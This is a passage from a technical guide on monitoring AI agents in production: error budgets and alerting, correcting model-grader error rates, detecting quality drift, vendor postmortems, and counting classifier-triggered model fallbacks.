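| Ticket | 3 days | 12 hours | 1 | 10% | 10.7% |

If every run fails, the first rule sends a page after about 40 minutes. If half fail, the second rule sends one after four to five hours. An agent that performs exactly at its objective will exceed the last rule's threshold on both windows about a third of the time. A team that finds this annoying can raise the threshold to 1.5.

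The short windows are longer than Google's because agents run less often than web servers handle requests. An agent with 10,000 runs in 28 days makes about 15 an hour. If runs start at random times, 29% of five-minute windows contain none, which leaves the failure share undefined and can keep the alert from firing. About 2% of 15-minute windows are empty. An agent with five runs a day has too few for any of these rules to work.

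### Tasks of many steps

A long task gives an agent more chances to fail. Suppose that a run has n steps, that each succeeds with probability p whatever happened in the others, and that one failed step ruins the run. Then:

run success = pⁿ

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 20-step run succeeds 82% of the time, and a 69-step run slightly less than half the time. For a 20-step run to succeed 95% of the time, each step must succeed 99.74% of the time.

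Real agents don't meet these assumptions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from the same formula, then shows that language models' accuracy per step changes over a long task and that they may correct their own mistakes. The formula underestimates an agent's chance of success if the agent corrects its mistakes, and overestimates it if accuracy falls as the run gets longer.

Wan and colleagues tested the formula using measurements of each task both alone and as part of a chain. For chains of two tasks, multiplying the separate success rates predicted the result almost exactly. For chains of 20, it predicted 41.4% success, but the models achieved 74.4%. Part of that gap comes from the grading, which checked only the last task and any earlier ones the grader considered essential. Successful runs made a median of 14 tool calls for 20 nominal tasks, so many probably skipped some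 of the work. The rest of the gap may be real, since a model that succeeds at the early tasks in an environment tends to succeed at the later ones too. The formula is useful as a warning about long tasks, but an operator should measure the success of whole runs rather than calculate it.

Objectives for an agent's components don't determine how reliable the agent is. Suppose that a run uses five components and fails if and only if at least one of them fails. If each component works in exactly 99% of runs, then between 95% and 99% of runs succeed. The rate is 95% if no two components fail in the same run, and 99% if they all fail in the same runs. Real agents can fall outside this range. An agent can exceed 99% by retrying failed calls, and it can fall well below 95% if it makes mistakes while every component works, such as paying the wrong supplier.

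Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model to identify the earliest error behind each of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 71 runs, the error arose in the agent's own plans, beliefs or working information. It arose in a tool interface or an external system in only 12, so objectives for the tools would have covered about an eighth of the failures. The errors typically came about a fifth of the way into the run. Many later steps can then execute correctly on a false premise, and an indicator that counts steps will record them as good.

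Component objectives are still useful for finding the cause of a failure. Google advises that a component on which an important action depends should be at least as reliable as that action. It also warns against multiplying the failure rates of redundant copies. Two copies of a service that each work 99.9% of the time appear to give 99.9999% together, but they usually share software, networks or control systems that can bring both down. An operator who uses a second model as a backup should likewise allow for shared failures if both models depend on the same prompt and tools.

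### One objective for each agent or one for each tier

If each agent has an objective and four alert rules with three settings each, a company with 1,000 agents has to set 13,000 numbers, or 13 per agent. Google strongly advises against giving each service its own alert settings when there are many services. Its example instead sorts requests into five classes, ranging from critical requests with a 99.99% target to requests with no objective.

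The company could base each agent's reliability objective on its risk tier, but the tiers reflect possible harm, not how often an agent needs to succeed. An objective of 90% may be acceptable for the high-tier invoice agent if it usually fails by passing an unreadable invoice to a clerk. A low-tier agent that only reads data may need 99% because 30 other agents use its output.

It works better to let the risk tier determine who responds and how quickly, and to give each kind of agent a template for what counts as a good run. Microsoft's package lists four such templates, for support, coding, research and data-pipeline agents. The owner then chooses the objective from a short list, perhaps 90%, 95% or 99%, and each value comes with tested alert thresholds. Every agent still has its own error budget, because agents can share settings without pooling their runs. Some faults, such as a payment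 to an unauthorised account, should have no error budget.

### Who acts when the budget is spent

Google asks for a written policy, agreed in advance, that states what will happen when the budget runs out and who will do it. Typical measures are putting reliability repairs ahead of new features or stopping the release of changes. The policy should also cover failures that another team caused. Google considers it better for users if the team freezes changes in that case too, though it also describes the view that the team should carry on as usual because the fault wasn't its own.

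Freezing changes helps less with agents than with ordinary software, because an agent can get worse even when its owner changes nothing. The model provider may update the model, or customers may start asking harder questions. The owner can instead restrict what the agent does on its own. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) makes this a rule: an agent gets more autonomy while plenty of its budget remains and needs more human review as the budget shrinks. The rule is sensible but unproven, because the paper's three empirical studies classify public reports of failures, tools and deployments and don't measure whether the rule reduces faults.

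For the support agent, the policy might require its owner to read the latest bad runs when a quarter of the budget remains, and a person to approve every action once none remains. The agent makes about 357 runs a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes about 30 hours of work a day, or about four full-time staff, and the policy can't work without them. The policy also needs to count each correction by a reviewer as a bad run. Otherwise, because reviewers will correct mistakes before customers see them, complaints will fall and the indicator will recover even though the agent is no better.

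Automatic measures also need care. Microsoft's package can trip a circuit breaker that cuts off an agent when it exhausts its error budget. This is reasonable if people can take over the work, but if the agent is halfway through a tax filing due that evening, cutting it off could do more harm than its faults.

### How many companies set objectives

Monte Carlo's *Agents in Production* (2026) reports an early-2026 survey of 260 people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. The respondents were 165 builders, who develop and run agents, and 95 engineering leaders. Among leaders, 62% said their agents had defined objectives or service-level agreements (contractual promises to customers), compared with 54% of builders. Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring for data and AI systems, presents this as one sign that leaders are too optimistic.

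The samples are too small to support that conclusion. For random samples of this size, the margin of error on the eight-point difference is about 12 points, so there may be no difference. The release also doesn't indicate that the leaders and builders came from the same companies. The question combined objectives with agreements, so a company that only guarantees its customers 99% uptime could answer yes without having defined what counts as a good run.

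The same survey found that 52% of builders discover problems through customer complaints. Customers will always report some faults, even in a well-monitored fleet. The published figures also don't compare agents that have objectives with agents that don't, so they can't show whether setting an objective helps a company find faults before its customers do.

### Whether error budgets suit agents

Error budgets work best when failures are easy to count and independent of each other, and agents' failures are often neither. A failed web request returns an error code, but somebody has to judge whether a support agent's answer was good, and two people may disagree. The budget also counts a clumsy sentence the same as a wrongly cancelled order. Google accepts a version of this problem for web services. It notes that a single four-hour outage probably annoys fewer users than a constant trickle of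 errors, though both can use up the same amount of the budget.

The assumption that runs are independent fails in several ways. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that an agent's chance of succeeding on every repeated run often differs from the product of its single-run success rates. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between tasks from variation between attempts at the same task, because agents show both. Telukunta and colleagues note that failures can also coincide across a fleet because many agents share a model.

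Suppose the support agent's 10,000 runs fall into 100 batches of 100 similar requests, and each batch either succeeds or fails as a whole. If the long-run failure share is 5%, the share in any one period will usually lie between about 1% and 9%, even though the agent hasn't changed. If runs failed independently, the share would usually lie between 4.6% and 5.4%. The first agent could therefore use up its budget one month and very little of it the next, by chance.

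A count of 500 bad runs is correct whether or not the runs share a cause. But a shared cause makes the indicator a poor forecast, so the owner should look at how the failures cluster before deciding what to do. Web services have correlated failures too, such as outages. The difficulty of judging a run is the more serious objection, because the indicator is only as accurate as those judgments.

Even a rough target is usually defended as useful, because to set it the owner has to write down what a good run is, how many bad ones are acceptable and who will act when there are more. tianpan.co argues for starting with imperfect signals, such as how often users repeat a request, labelling them as imperfect in the document and correcting them as graded results come in. This seems right for most agents if the owner keeps checking the target against other evidence. Google does this by plotting the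 number of support tickets each day against the error budget lost that day. In its example, one day had 40 tickets but no loss of budget, which suggests that customers had a problem the indicator didn't measure.

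## Detecting a decline in answer quality

To check whether the support agent meets its objective of 95% good runs, someone has to judge its answers. The company has no correct answer on file for most questions, but it can estimate the share of good answers by grading a random sample later.

### Grading a random sample

Each night a program picks 50 of the agent's about 357 daily runs at random, and a person or a model grader (a language model with scoring instructions) marks each one good or bad. If 95% of all runs are good, the share of good runs in one night's sample will usually be within 6 points of 95%, and the share in a week's 350 sampled runs will usually be within about 2.3 points. An agent with five runs a day produces too few for samples of this size, so it needs other methods.

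Easier ways of choosing runs distort the result. Conversations that ended in a complaint show what goes wrong but not how often. If the tracing software keeps every run with an error and a tenth of the rest, a sample of stored traces will overstate the failure rate unless each run without an error is counted ten times. The traces must also include the text of the runs, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default.

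Grading 50 runs a day takes a person about four hours at five minutes a run. A model grader is much cheaper, but it misjudges some runs. People make mistakes too, so two people should grade some of the same runs, without seeing the model grader's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue, showed that verdict on its labelling form and acknowledges that this pulls people's labels towards it.

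### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct a model grader's results with a formula from 1978, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which also serves for imperfect medical tests:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here p is the true share of good runs, and q is the share of all runs that the grader marks good. The sensitivity, Se, is the share of good runs that the grader marks good, and the specificity, Sp, is the share of bad runs that it marks bad. The runs marked good consist of good runs, p × Se, and bad runs marked good by mistake, (1 − p) × (1 − Sp). Setting q equal to the sum of these two shares and solving for p gives the formula.

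Suppose the grader passes 95% of good runs (Se = 0.95) and fails 70% of bad ones (Sp = 0.70). When 95% of runs are good, it passes 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 91.75% of all runs. When 85% are good, it passes 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 85.25%. A true fall of 10 points therefore looks like a fall of 6.5 points. The formula recovers the true values, (0.9175 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 95% and (0.8525 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 85%.

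The grader shrinks every change to the true change multiplied by the denominator, 0.65 here. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calls this factor J and recommends checking it before trusting any corrected figure. A small J also increases the number of runs that must be graded. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 95% to 85% at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 370 graded runs from before the fall and 370 from after it. With a perfect grader, it would need about 140 of each.

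To estimate Se and Sp, people grade some runs that the model has also graded. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a grader with Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.70 passes 30% of responses. Bringing the 95% interval for p under 10 points takes about 200 human labels, half for good responses and half for bad ones, however many responses the model grades. With fewer labels, the correction can become useless. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labels for each of two test conditions, and the corrected difference between them could lie anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 points. In the catalogue study, one specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it came out below zero.

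Measuring Sp for a good agent takes many runs, because only about 100 in 2,000 random runs are bad, but the estimated level depends much more on Se. In the example, using 0.60 instead of 0.70 for Sp changes the estimate from 95% to 94%, while using 0.93 instead of 0.95 for Se changes it to 98%. Sp matters more for the size of a drop. With Sp at 0.60, the 10-point drop is estimated at nearly 12 points.

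Graders can be far worse than the one in the example. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a model grader caught about a fifth of the defect patterns in deployed agents that carry out transactions for customers. In one batch it reported no defects, though human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula can't correct for this, because it gives 100% or more when q = 100%. The paper's one-in-five figure counts patterns, not individual runs, but as an illustration, if a grader caught only a fifth of bad runs (Sp = 0.20) and passed 95% of good ones, a real fall from 95% to 85% would show up as a fall of 1.5 points.

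Graders are more accurate on narrower tasks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87% sensitivity) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (97% specificity). The study then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs in which humans wrote both comments, which the labelled set did not contain. It describes the assumption that the rates carry over as plausible but untested.

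Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that needs neither Se nor Sp. Suppose people find 88 of 100 runs good, the grader passes 90 of the same 100, and it passes 92% of a much larger sample. The grader's pass rate is 2 points higher on the larger sample, so the simplest version adds 2 points to the human result and estimates 90%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares methods of this kind with the Rogan–Gladen formula, and in Fiedler's simulations these methods work better than the formula when the grader is poor. But Lee and colleagues show that they become biased if the labelled runs come from a different mix than the runs under study. They therefore suit a company whose staff grade part of every week's sample, while one that reuses old labels needs the Rogan–Gladen formula and must assume that the grader's error rates haven't changed.

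### When the grader is updated

A new version of the grader's model can change both error rates. Suppose it is stricter, with Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.90. If the agent's true success rate stays at 95%, the share of runs that pass drops from 91.75% to 86%, and the old correction turns this into 86.2%, so the operator sees a serious decline that never happened. A more lenient version, with Se = 0.99 and Sp = 0.50, can hide a real decline. If the agent's true success rate falls from 95% to 85% just as this version arrives, the grader passes 91.65% of runs, almost the same share as before.

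The company should therefore fix the version of the grader's model and the wording of its instructions. When it has to change either, it can run the old and new graders on the same stored runs and re-estimate Se and Sp from the human-labelled runs. Fiedler cites similar advice from LangChain and Microsoft. If the provider has already withdrawn the old model, the company can link the old figures to the new ones only through the labelled runs.

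Changing the agent's own model can have a similar effect, because a grader may judge one model's answers more accurately than another's. On biology exam questions, Fiedler found J = 0.18 for a grader on answers from Gemma 3 12B and J = 0.53 for the same grader on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Correcting both models' results with labels for only one model's answers produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Exam answers differ from agent runs, but people should still label some of a new model's runs before the company compares it with the old one.

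### Raising an alarm

An operator needs a rule for deciding when a drop in scores is more than chance. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general form of such a rule. The operator calculates a statistic from all the scores so far and raises an alarm the first time it exceeds a limit chosen to keep false alarms rare.

A control chart applies this to one day at a time, using the number of runs graded bad in each night's sample of 50. With the example grader, that number averages 4.1 while the agent is at 95%. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the average, which here is 10 runs, and the alarm goes off on any night when the count reaches it.

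A cumulative-sum test uses the same input but remembers earlier nights. It adds up the bad runs in excess of an allowance, here 5 a night, and never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + bad runs − 5)

The alarm sounds when the total reaches 8. Four nights with 7, 6, 8 and 7 bad runs bring the total to 2, 3, 6 and 8 and set it off, though none of them would cross the control chart's limit. If runs are independent, the average waiting times are:

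| True share of good runs | Control chart | Cumulative sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% (no decline) | A false alarm every 140 days | A false alarm every 160 days |
| 90% | 18 days | 9 to 10 days |
| 85% | 5 days | 4 days |

The control chart is slow to detect small, lasting declines, and the cumulative sum can miss any that stay within its allowance. Neither can detect mistakes that the grader misses. At these settings, 40 busy agents would produce about two false alarms a week, and more if bad runs come in batches. If a company recalculates the normal level every month so that the rule adapts to the agent, a decline of one point a month could go on for a year without an alarm.

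Synthetic tasks are test requests with known right answers, which the company sends to the live agent on a schedule. Because the tasks stay the same, the company can compare results task by task. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, 12 that passed last week fail tonight and 3 that failed last week now pass. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven less than 4% of the time. That is too often for a nightly alert, so the program should rerun the changed tasks before it alerts anyone. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run on every change.

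Synthetic tasks should take the same route as real requests but use a test account, so that a test refund, for example, moves no money. They miss kinds of request that nobody thought to include. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) ran a bank of synthetic questions on more than 20 internal releases over four weeks. The questions exposed invented product features, forgotten context and unsupported claims that ordinary software tests had missed. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) tracks one organisation's changing agent with a fixed subset of a larger test. It measures how well the subset reproduces the full score, but not how often the subset catches a decline.

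Direct tests of early warning have had discouraging results. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), accuracy fell within the first 20 turns of a dialogue, before any detector had a period of normal performance to use as a baseline. No detector passed any of the study's three evaluations. Substitute measures for accuracy gave no better warning. In 30 dialogues of 100 turns with GPT-4o-mini, answer consistency fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but only long after most of the accuracy had been lost.

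*ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) claims to forecast an agent's health eight hours ahead, with the direction of change correct 76.8% of the time. The test covered six agent profiles over 15 days, and the forecasts were of the system's own composite score, not graded quality. The score fell in 76.8% of cases, so always predicting a fall would have been right just as often.

### Whether the agent or its requests changed

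The share of good runs can fall without the agent getting worse, because the mix of requests can change. Suppose an agent handles 99% of address changes well but only 79% of refund requests. If 80% of requests are address changes and the rest are refund requests, the overall share is 95%. If a faulty batch of kettles then raises refund requests to half of the total, the share drops to 89%.

A change in the mix of requests can also hide a real decline. Suppose a new prompt cuts the share of good refund runs from 79% to 59% just as refunds shrink to 5% of requests. The overall share of good runs still rises to 97%. To remove the effect of the mix, the company calculates the share for each kind of task and weights it by that task's old proportion of requests: 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 59% = 91%. The same calculation gives 95% in the kettle case.

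This doesn't help if the refund requests have become harder. If live quality falls for every kind of task while the synthetic results hold steady, harder requests are a likely explanation, but so is a fault that the synthetic tasks don't trigger. Somebody should read the failed runs before deciding which it is. Customers get bad answers in either case, so the company has to act even if the agent hasn't changed.

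### Comparing versions

When the agent is at fault, the cause is often a change to it or to something it depends on. The record of each run should therefore include the kind of task and the versions of the model, the prompt, each tool and the surrounding software. OpenTelemetry's field for the model that answered is useful because a fallback may have replaced the model requested.

The engineer then compares versions within one kind of task. If a team tries prompt revision 15 on refunds first, the revision's overall share of good answers will look poor because refunds are hard, so the engineer should compare it with revision 14 on refunds. Sending a random tenth of requests to the old revision for a week is better still, because both revisions then receive the same mix of customers.

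A provider can also change a model without changing its name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that hosted providers rarely disclose version identifiers or details of updates. The company can at least record the dates of the provider's incident notices, such as OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which announced an investigation on 27 October before giving any cause.

Harmless-looking prompt changes can make answers much worse. Commey tested five prompt conditions on two small models, with 30 cases for each type of task. Adding general rules to the user prompt cut one model's passes from 26 of 30 to 9 on a test of answering from documents with citations. Stricter instructions about output format improved data extraction for both models. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen set of tests whenever the model,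 the prompt, the retrieval method or the underlying documents change. The results should be compared for broken requirements, such as new factual errors, rather than different wording.

Updates to the surrounding software need the same tests. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined releases of a coding agent and found substantial declines in quality that had reached users. The project had more than 300 automated tests, but none measured how well the agent solved coding tasks or checked that its token use stayed within a limit.

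### Declines that users noticed first

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a decline in the quality of answers from its Claude models. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. One made some models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes discarded the most likely next word. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change made the routing error more frequent, and at its peak, during one hour on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

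Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from normal variation and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups had not revealed the bugs. Anthropic says this was because its evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug.

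An overall quality figure would have been a poor way to detect the routing error in its first weeks. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the share of good answers would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points. Detecting a drop that small from 95% takes about 12,500 perfectly graded runs before the change and as many after. Some users were affected much more than the overall figure would suggest, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of active Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Comparing quality by server type would probably have revealed the fault much sooner.

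OpenAI's investigation of its coding agent, Codex, was less conclusive. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that public complaints increased around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025, while the team's own use and main product metrics showed no immediate sign of a problem. The team matched user reports to the hardware that had served those users and tested different hardware, software versions and prompts. It found slightly worse performance on some older hardware and a bug, affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions, that made answers switch language mid-sentence.

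Codex users had also connected more tools, and more of their sessions ran long enough for the software to replace the conversation with a summary, which lowers performance when it happens repeatedly. Tibo concluded on 31 October that no single large fault explained the complaints.

One fault remained after that investigation. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside developer, johnzfitch, traces it to a security measure released on 1 October 2025. Johnzfitch reported the fault, with measurements, on 8 January 2026. OpenAI's *fix* removed the measure because it withheld settings that some programs need to run at full speed. By johnzfitch's dates, the fault lasted about 100 days. It slowed the agent's tools rather than directly making its answers worse, so a grader that saw only the answers could easily have missed it.

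In spring 2026, users again noticed a decline in Claude Code's quality before Anthropic's measurements showed it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes.

| Start | Change | End | Why the measurements did not reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 March | Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | 7 April | Tests had shown a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted |
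| 26 March | A bug repeatedly erased earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 10 April | Only resumed sessions triggered it, and two unrelated internal changes made it hard to reproduce |
| 16 April | An instruction to keep answers short | 20 April | Several weeks of tests had shown no loss |

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. It found the effect of the third change by removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

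InfoQ (2026) describes an audit in which an outside user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited code to editing straight away, though Anthropic has not confirmed all her claims. Operators can measure this kind of change in behaviour from traces without a grader, but someone still has to check whether the agent's work is worse.

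These accounts don't show how often monitoring succeeds, because companies have little reason to publish a postmortem of a decline they caught before users did. But they are a reason to chart complaints, as Google does, and to break them down by version. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. In 2026 it added a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, gradual releases for riskier changes, and a requirement that more of its staff use the same version as customers.

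## What a fallback rate measures

An agent's answers can also get worse because something other than its intended model produced them. If the model is unavailable or declines a request, the software around the agent often switches to a substitute, such as another model, a standard reply or a member of staff. This switch is called a fallback. The fallback rate is the share of requests, runs or sessions (conversations with a user) that had at least one fallback.

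Software can count fallbacks without grading any answers, so the rate is easy to track. It is also easy to misread, because "fallback" refers to four events with different causes.

| Kind of fallback | Example | What a rise suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another provider after an outage | The support agent's usual model is down, so a second company's model answers | Outages at the provider, or a usage limit that is too low |
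| Another model after a safety classifier declines | A question about a toxin goes to a less capable model | A change in the classifier, the requests or the documents that the agent reads |
| Canned or default answer | The customer gets "We'll get back to you" | A broken tool or search, or questions the agent was never built for |
| Handover to a person | A clerk takes over a disputed refund | Harder cases, more customers asking for a person, or a stricter approval rule |

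Suppose the support agent has 600 fallbacks in its 10,000 runs in March and another 600 in its 10,000 runs in April.

| Kind | March | April |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another provider | 400 | 20 |
| Another model | 50 | 60 |
| Canned answer | 50 | 420 |
| Person | 100 | 100 |
| Combined rate | 6% | 6% |

The combined fallback rate was the same in March and April. In March a provider had an outage, but most of the affected customers still got an answer. In April 420 customers got a canned reply instead of an answer, perhaps because the agent's search tool had broken. The rate would also stay the same if the transfer to human staff failed and every customer waiting for a transfer got a canned reply.

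One run can include several kinds of fallback. For example, the first provider fails, the backup model declines the request, and the customer gets a canned answer. The trace should record each switch, but the last one matters most for the monthly count because it determines what the customer received.

### Requests, runs and sessions

A fallback rate can vary tenfold depending on what it counts. Suppose an agent has 1,000 sessions of ten turns each. In 50 of them, the main model declines the sixth turn, and a substitute answers that turn and the remaining four. The fallback rate is 5% if it counts sessions with a fallback, 2.5% if it counts turns the substitute answered, and 0.5% if it counts turns the main model declined.

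| Rate | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions with a fallback | 50 ÷ 1,000 | 5% |
| Turns that the substitute answered | 250 ÷ 10,000 | 2.5% |
| Turns that the main model declined | 50 ÷ 10,000 | 0.5% |

All three rates are correct, but they measure different things. The first is the share of conversations with any fallback, the second is how much of the work the substitute did, and the third is how often the classifier intervened.

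The rate per run also rises with the length of the run. If each request has a 1% chance of a fallback, independently of the others, about 18% of runs with 20 requests will include at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). In practice fallbacks cluster, because the text that caused the first one usually stays in the conversation.

### How Claude Fable 5 switches models

Anthropic has documented the second kind of fallback in detail. It launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for possible misuse and can stop the model from responding. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier declines a request, the API, the interface through which a customer's software calls the model, returns HTTP status 200, the code for success. The response has the stop reason `refusal` and usually a category, such as `cyber` or `bio`. Monitoring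 that looks only at error codes will count this response as a success. In a batch job, the result of a declined request also has the type `succeeded`.

Anthropic's own apps then switch to another model by default and tell the user. API customers have to turn fallback on, either by naming up to three substitutes or by letting Anthropic choose. The API then sends the same request to the substitute and returns one response, whose `model` field shows which model answered.

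Only a classifier's decision triggers this switch. If Fable 5 is overloaded or its servers fail, the API returns the error and the customer's software has to find another provider. A company that uses both methods therefore has two sources of fallback records and can easily count them separately.

Later Claude models use the same mechanism with different substitutes. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the permitted substitutes for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Opus 5 can fall back only to Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5.5 only to Sonnet 5. For Haiku 5.5, the customer's software has to retry the request itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude apps send that newer model's flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and its flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

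An upgrade can therefore raise an agent's fallback rate. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that Opus 5 does not fall back on biology questions, while Opus 5.5 does for subjects such as virology and toxicology, because Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a new folder of lab reports could raise an agent's rate even if its users keep asking the same questions.

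### Counting the substitute's answers

When Fable 5 declines a turn and Opus answers it, the response contains a marker, a content block of type `fallback` that names both models. Counting these markers misses later turns that Opus also answers. For about an hour, the API usually sends further turns in the conversation straight to Opus, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. No model declined those later turns, so they carry no marker. In the example with 1,000 sessions, the operator would find 50 markers although the substitute answered 250 turns.

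The later turns do appear in `usage.iterations`, which records each attempt to answer the request. An attempt by a substitute has the type `fallback_message`. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) recommend using this record rather than the markers. Their sample code treats every response with such an entry as the substitute's answer. This slightly overcounts answers, because if the last substitute also declines, its refusal has the same type of entry. Anthropic's current documentation therefore adds a check that the stop reason is not `refusal`.

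| Event | Stop reason is `refusal` | `fallback_message` entry | Count as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 answers | No | No | Served as intended |
| Fable 5 declines and Opus answers | No | Yes | Served by the substitute |
| A later turn goes straight to Opus | No | Yes | Served by the substitute |
| Fable 5 and Opus both decline | Yes | Yes | Not served |
| Fable 5 declines and Opus is overloaded | Yes | No | Not served |
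| Fable 5 declines and the customer has set no fallback | Yes | No | Not served |

A company that writes its own retry code gets two responses for each declined request, a refusal and then an answer. It has to link them in its records, or 100 declined requests will look like 200 requests, half of them refused.

Changes to the API can also change the marker count. In the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, sticky routing applied only to responses that arrive all at once. It now also applies to streaming, where text arrives piece by piece. Before the change, Fable 5 could decline every turn of a streamed conversation and leave a marker each time. Now such a conversation usually has one marker. An operator counting markers would have seen fallbacks drop sharply, although Opus was answering about as many turns as before.

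Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, uses both units. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect records the substitute for each generated response, including turns under sticky routing, and adds up the fallbacks for each test case. It also warns that a refusal typically scores zero if no substitute answers instead, just like a task the model failed. A company's own grader can have the same flaw, so that an agent seems to have become less competent when a classifier has stopped it from trying.

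### When the substitute doesn't answer

If Opus, the fallback model, is overloaded or the customer has reached their usage limit for it, the API returns the original refusal without trying Opus, sometimes with the name of a model to retry. The fallback rate then falls even though more customers go without an answer.

Anthropic advises customers to set the substitute's limit high enough for the number of refusals they expect, but the substitute needs more capacity than that because sticky routing also sends it the later turns of those conversations. If Fable 5 declines 15 requests a minute and each of those conversations continues for another four turns, Opus has to handle 75 requests a minute. Declined requests also count against Fable 5's own limit, which they did not in June, and Anthropic now charges for some of them, including those declined for biology.

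To catch failed fallbacks, Anthropic suggests recording one event for each refusal and one for each answer from a substitute, then alerting on the gap between the two counts. Sticky turns can distort this gap. Suppose Fable 5 declines 70 turns and Opus answers 50 of them, leaving 20 unanswered. If Opus also answers 200 later sticky turns, the operator counts 70 refusals and 250 substitute answers, which hides the 20 unanswered turns. It is safer to alert on the number of responses that end with the stop reason `refusal`, which is 20 here.

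Refusals may also get through because some requests lack a fallback setting. Each API request needs its own, and Bricken and colleagues warn that retry buttons and tool steps often build their requests separately and leave it out. An agent that delegates work must set it for each sub-agent. If Fable 5 declines one sub-agent's request, only that sub-agent moves to Opus, so a single run can contain work by both models.

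### Changes that come from the classifier

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The company had deliberately made them strict, and most requests about biology and chemistry fell back to Opus 4.8.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests across its products. Anthropic had rewritten the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. A customer's agent could therefore fall back much less often without any change to its prompt, its tools or its users' questions, so a lower fallback rate doesn't by itself show that the owner has improved the agent.

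The two figures cannot be combined into a new overall rate, because Anthropic did not say what share of the original fallbacks concerned biology. If the launch rate was 5%, the new rate would be 0.75% if all the original fallbacks concerned biology, and 4.15% if only a fifth did.

A classifier can also raise the fallback rate. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after its launch and later restored it with a new cybersecurity classifier. The company acknowledged that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. After seeing the rate rise, the owner of a coding agent might have spent days looking for a fault in the agent.

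An engineer can separate these causes by resending stored requests that Fable 5 answered last month. If it now declines many of them, the classifier has probably changed. If it still answers them, the cause is more likely the agent's newer requests or documents. The test requests should not include the fallback setting, because sticky routing could then send them straight to the substitute. The category of each refusal also helps identify the cause, and a rise only in `cyber` refusals on the day of an announced update needs little further investigation.

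### An average of 5%

Suppose a drug company has 100 agents with equal traffic and a fallback rate of 5% across all requests. Five of the agents work on biology and have a fallback rate of 60%. The other 95 must then average (100 × 5% − 5 × 60%) ÷ 95, or about 2.1%, so it's possible that no agent has a rate near 5%.

A fleet's average fallback rate, like its overall failure share, hides trouble in a single agent. A list of agents sorted by fallback rate, with each agent's rate from the previous month alongside, would reveal it.

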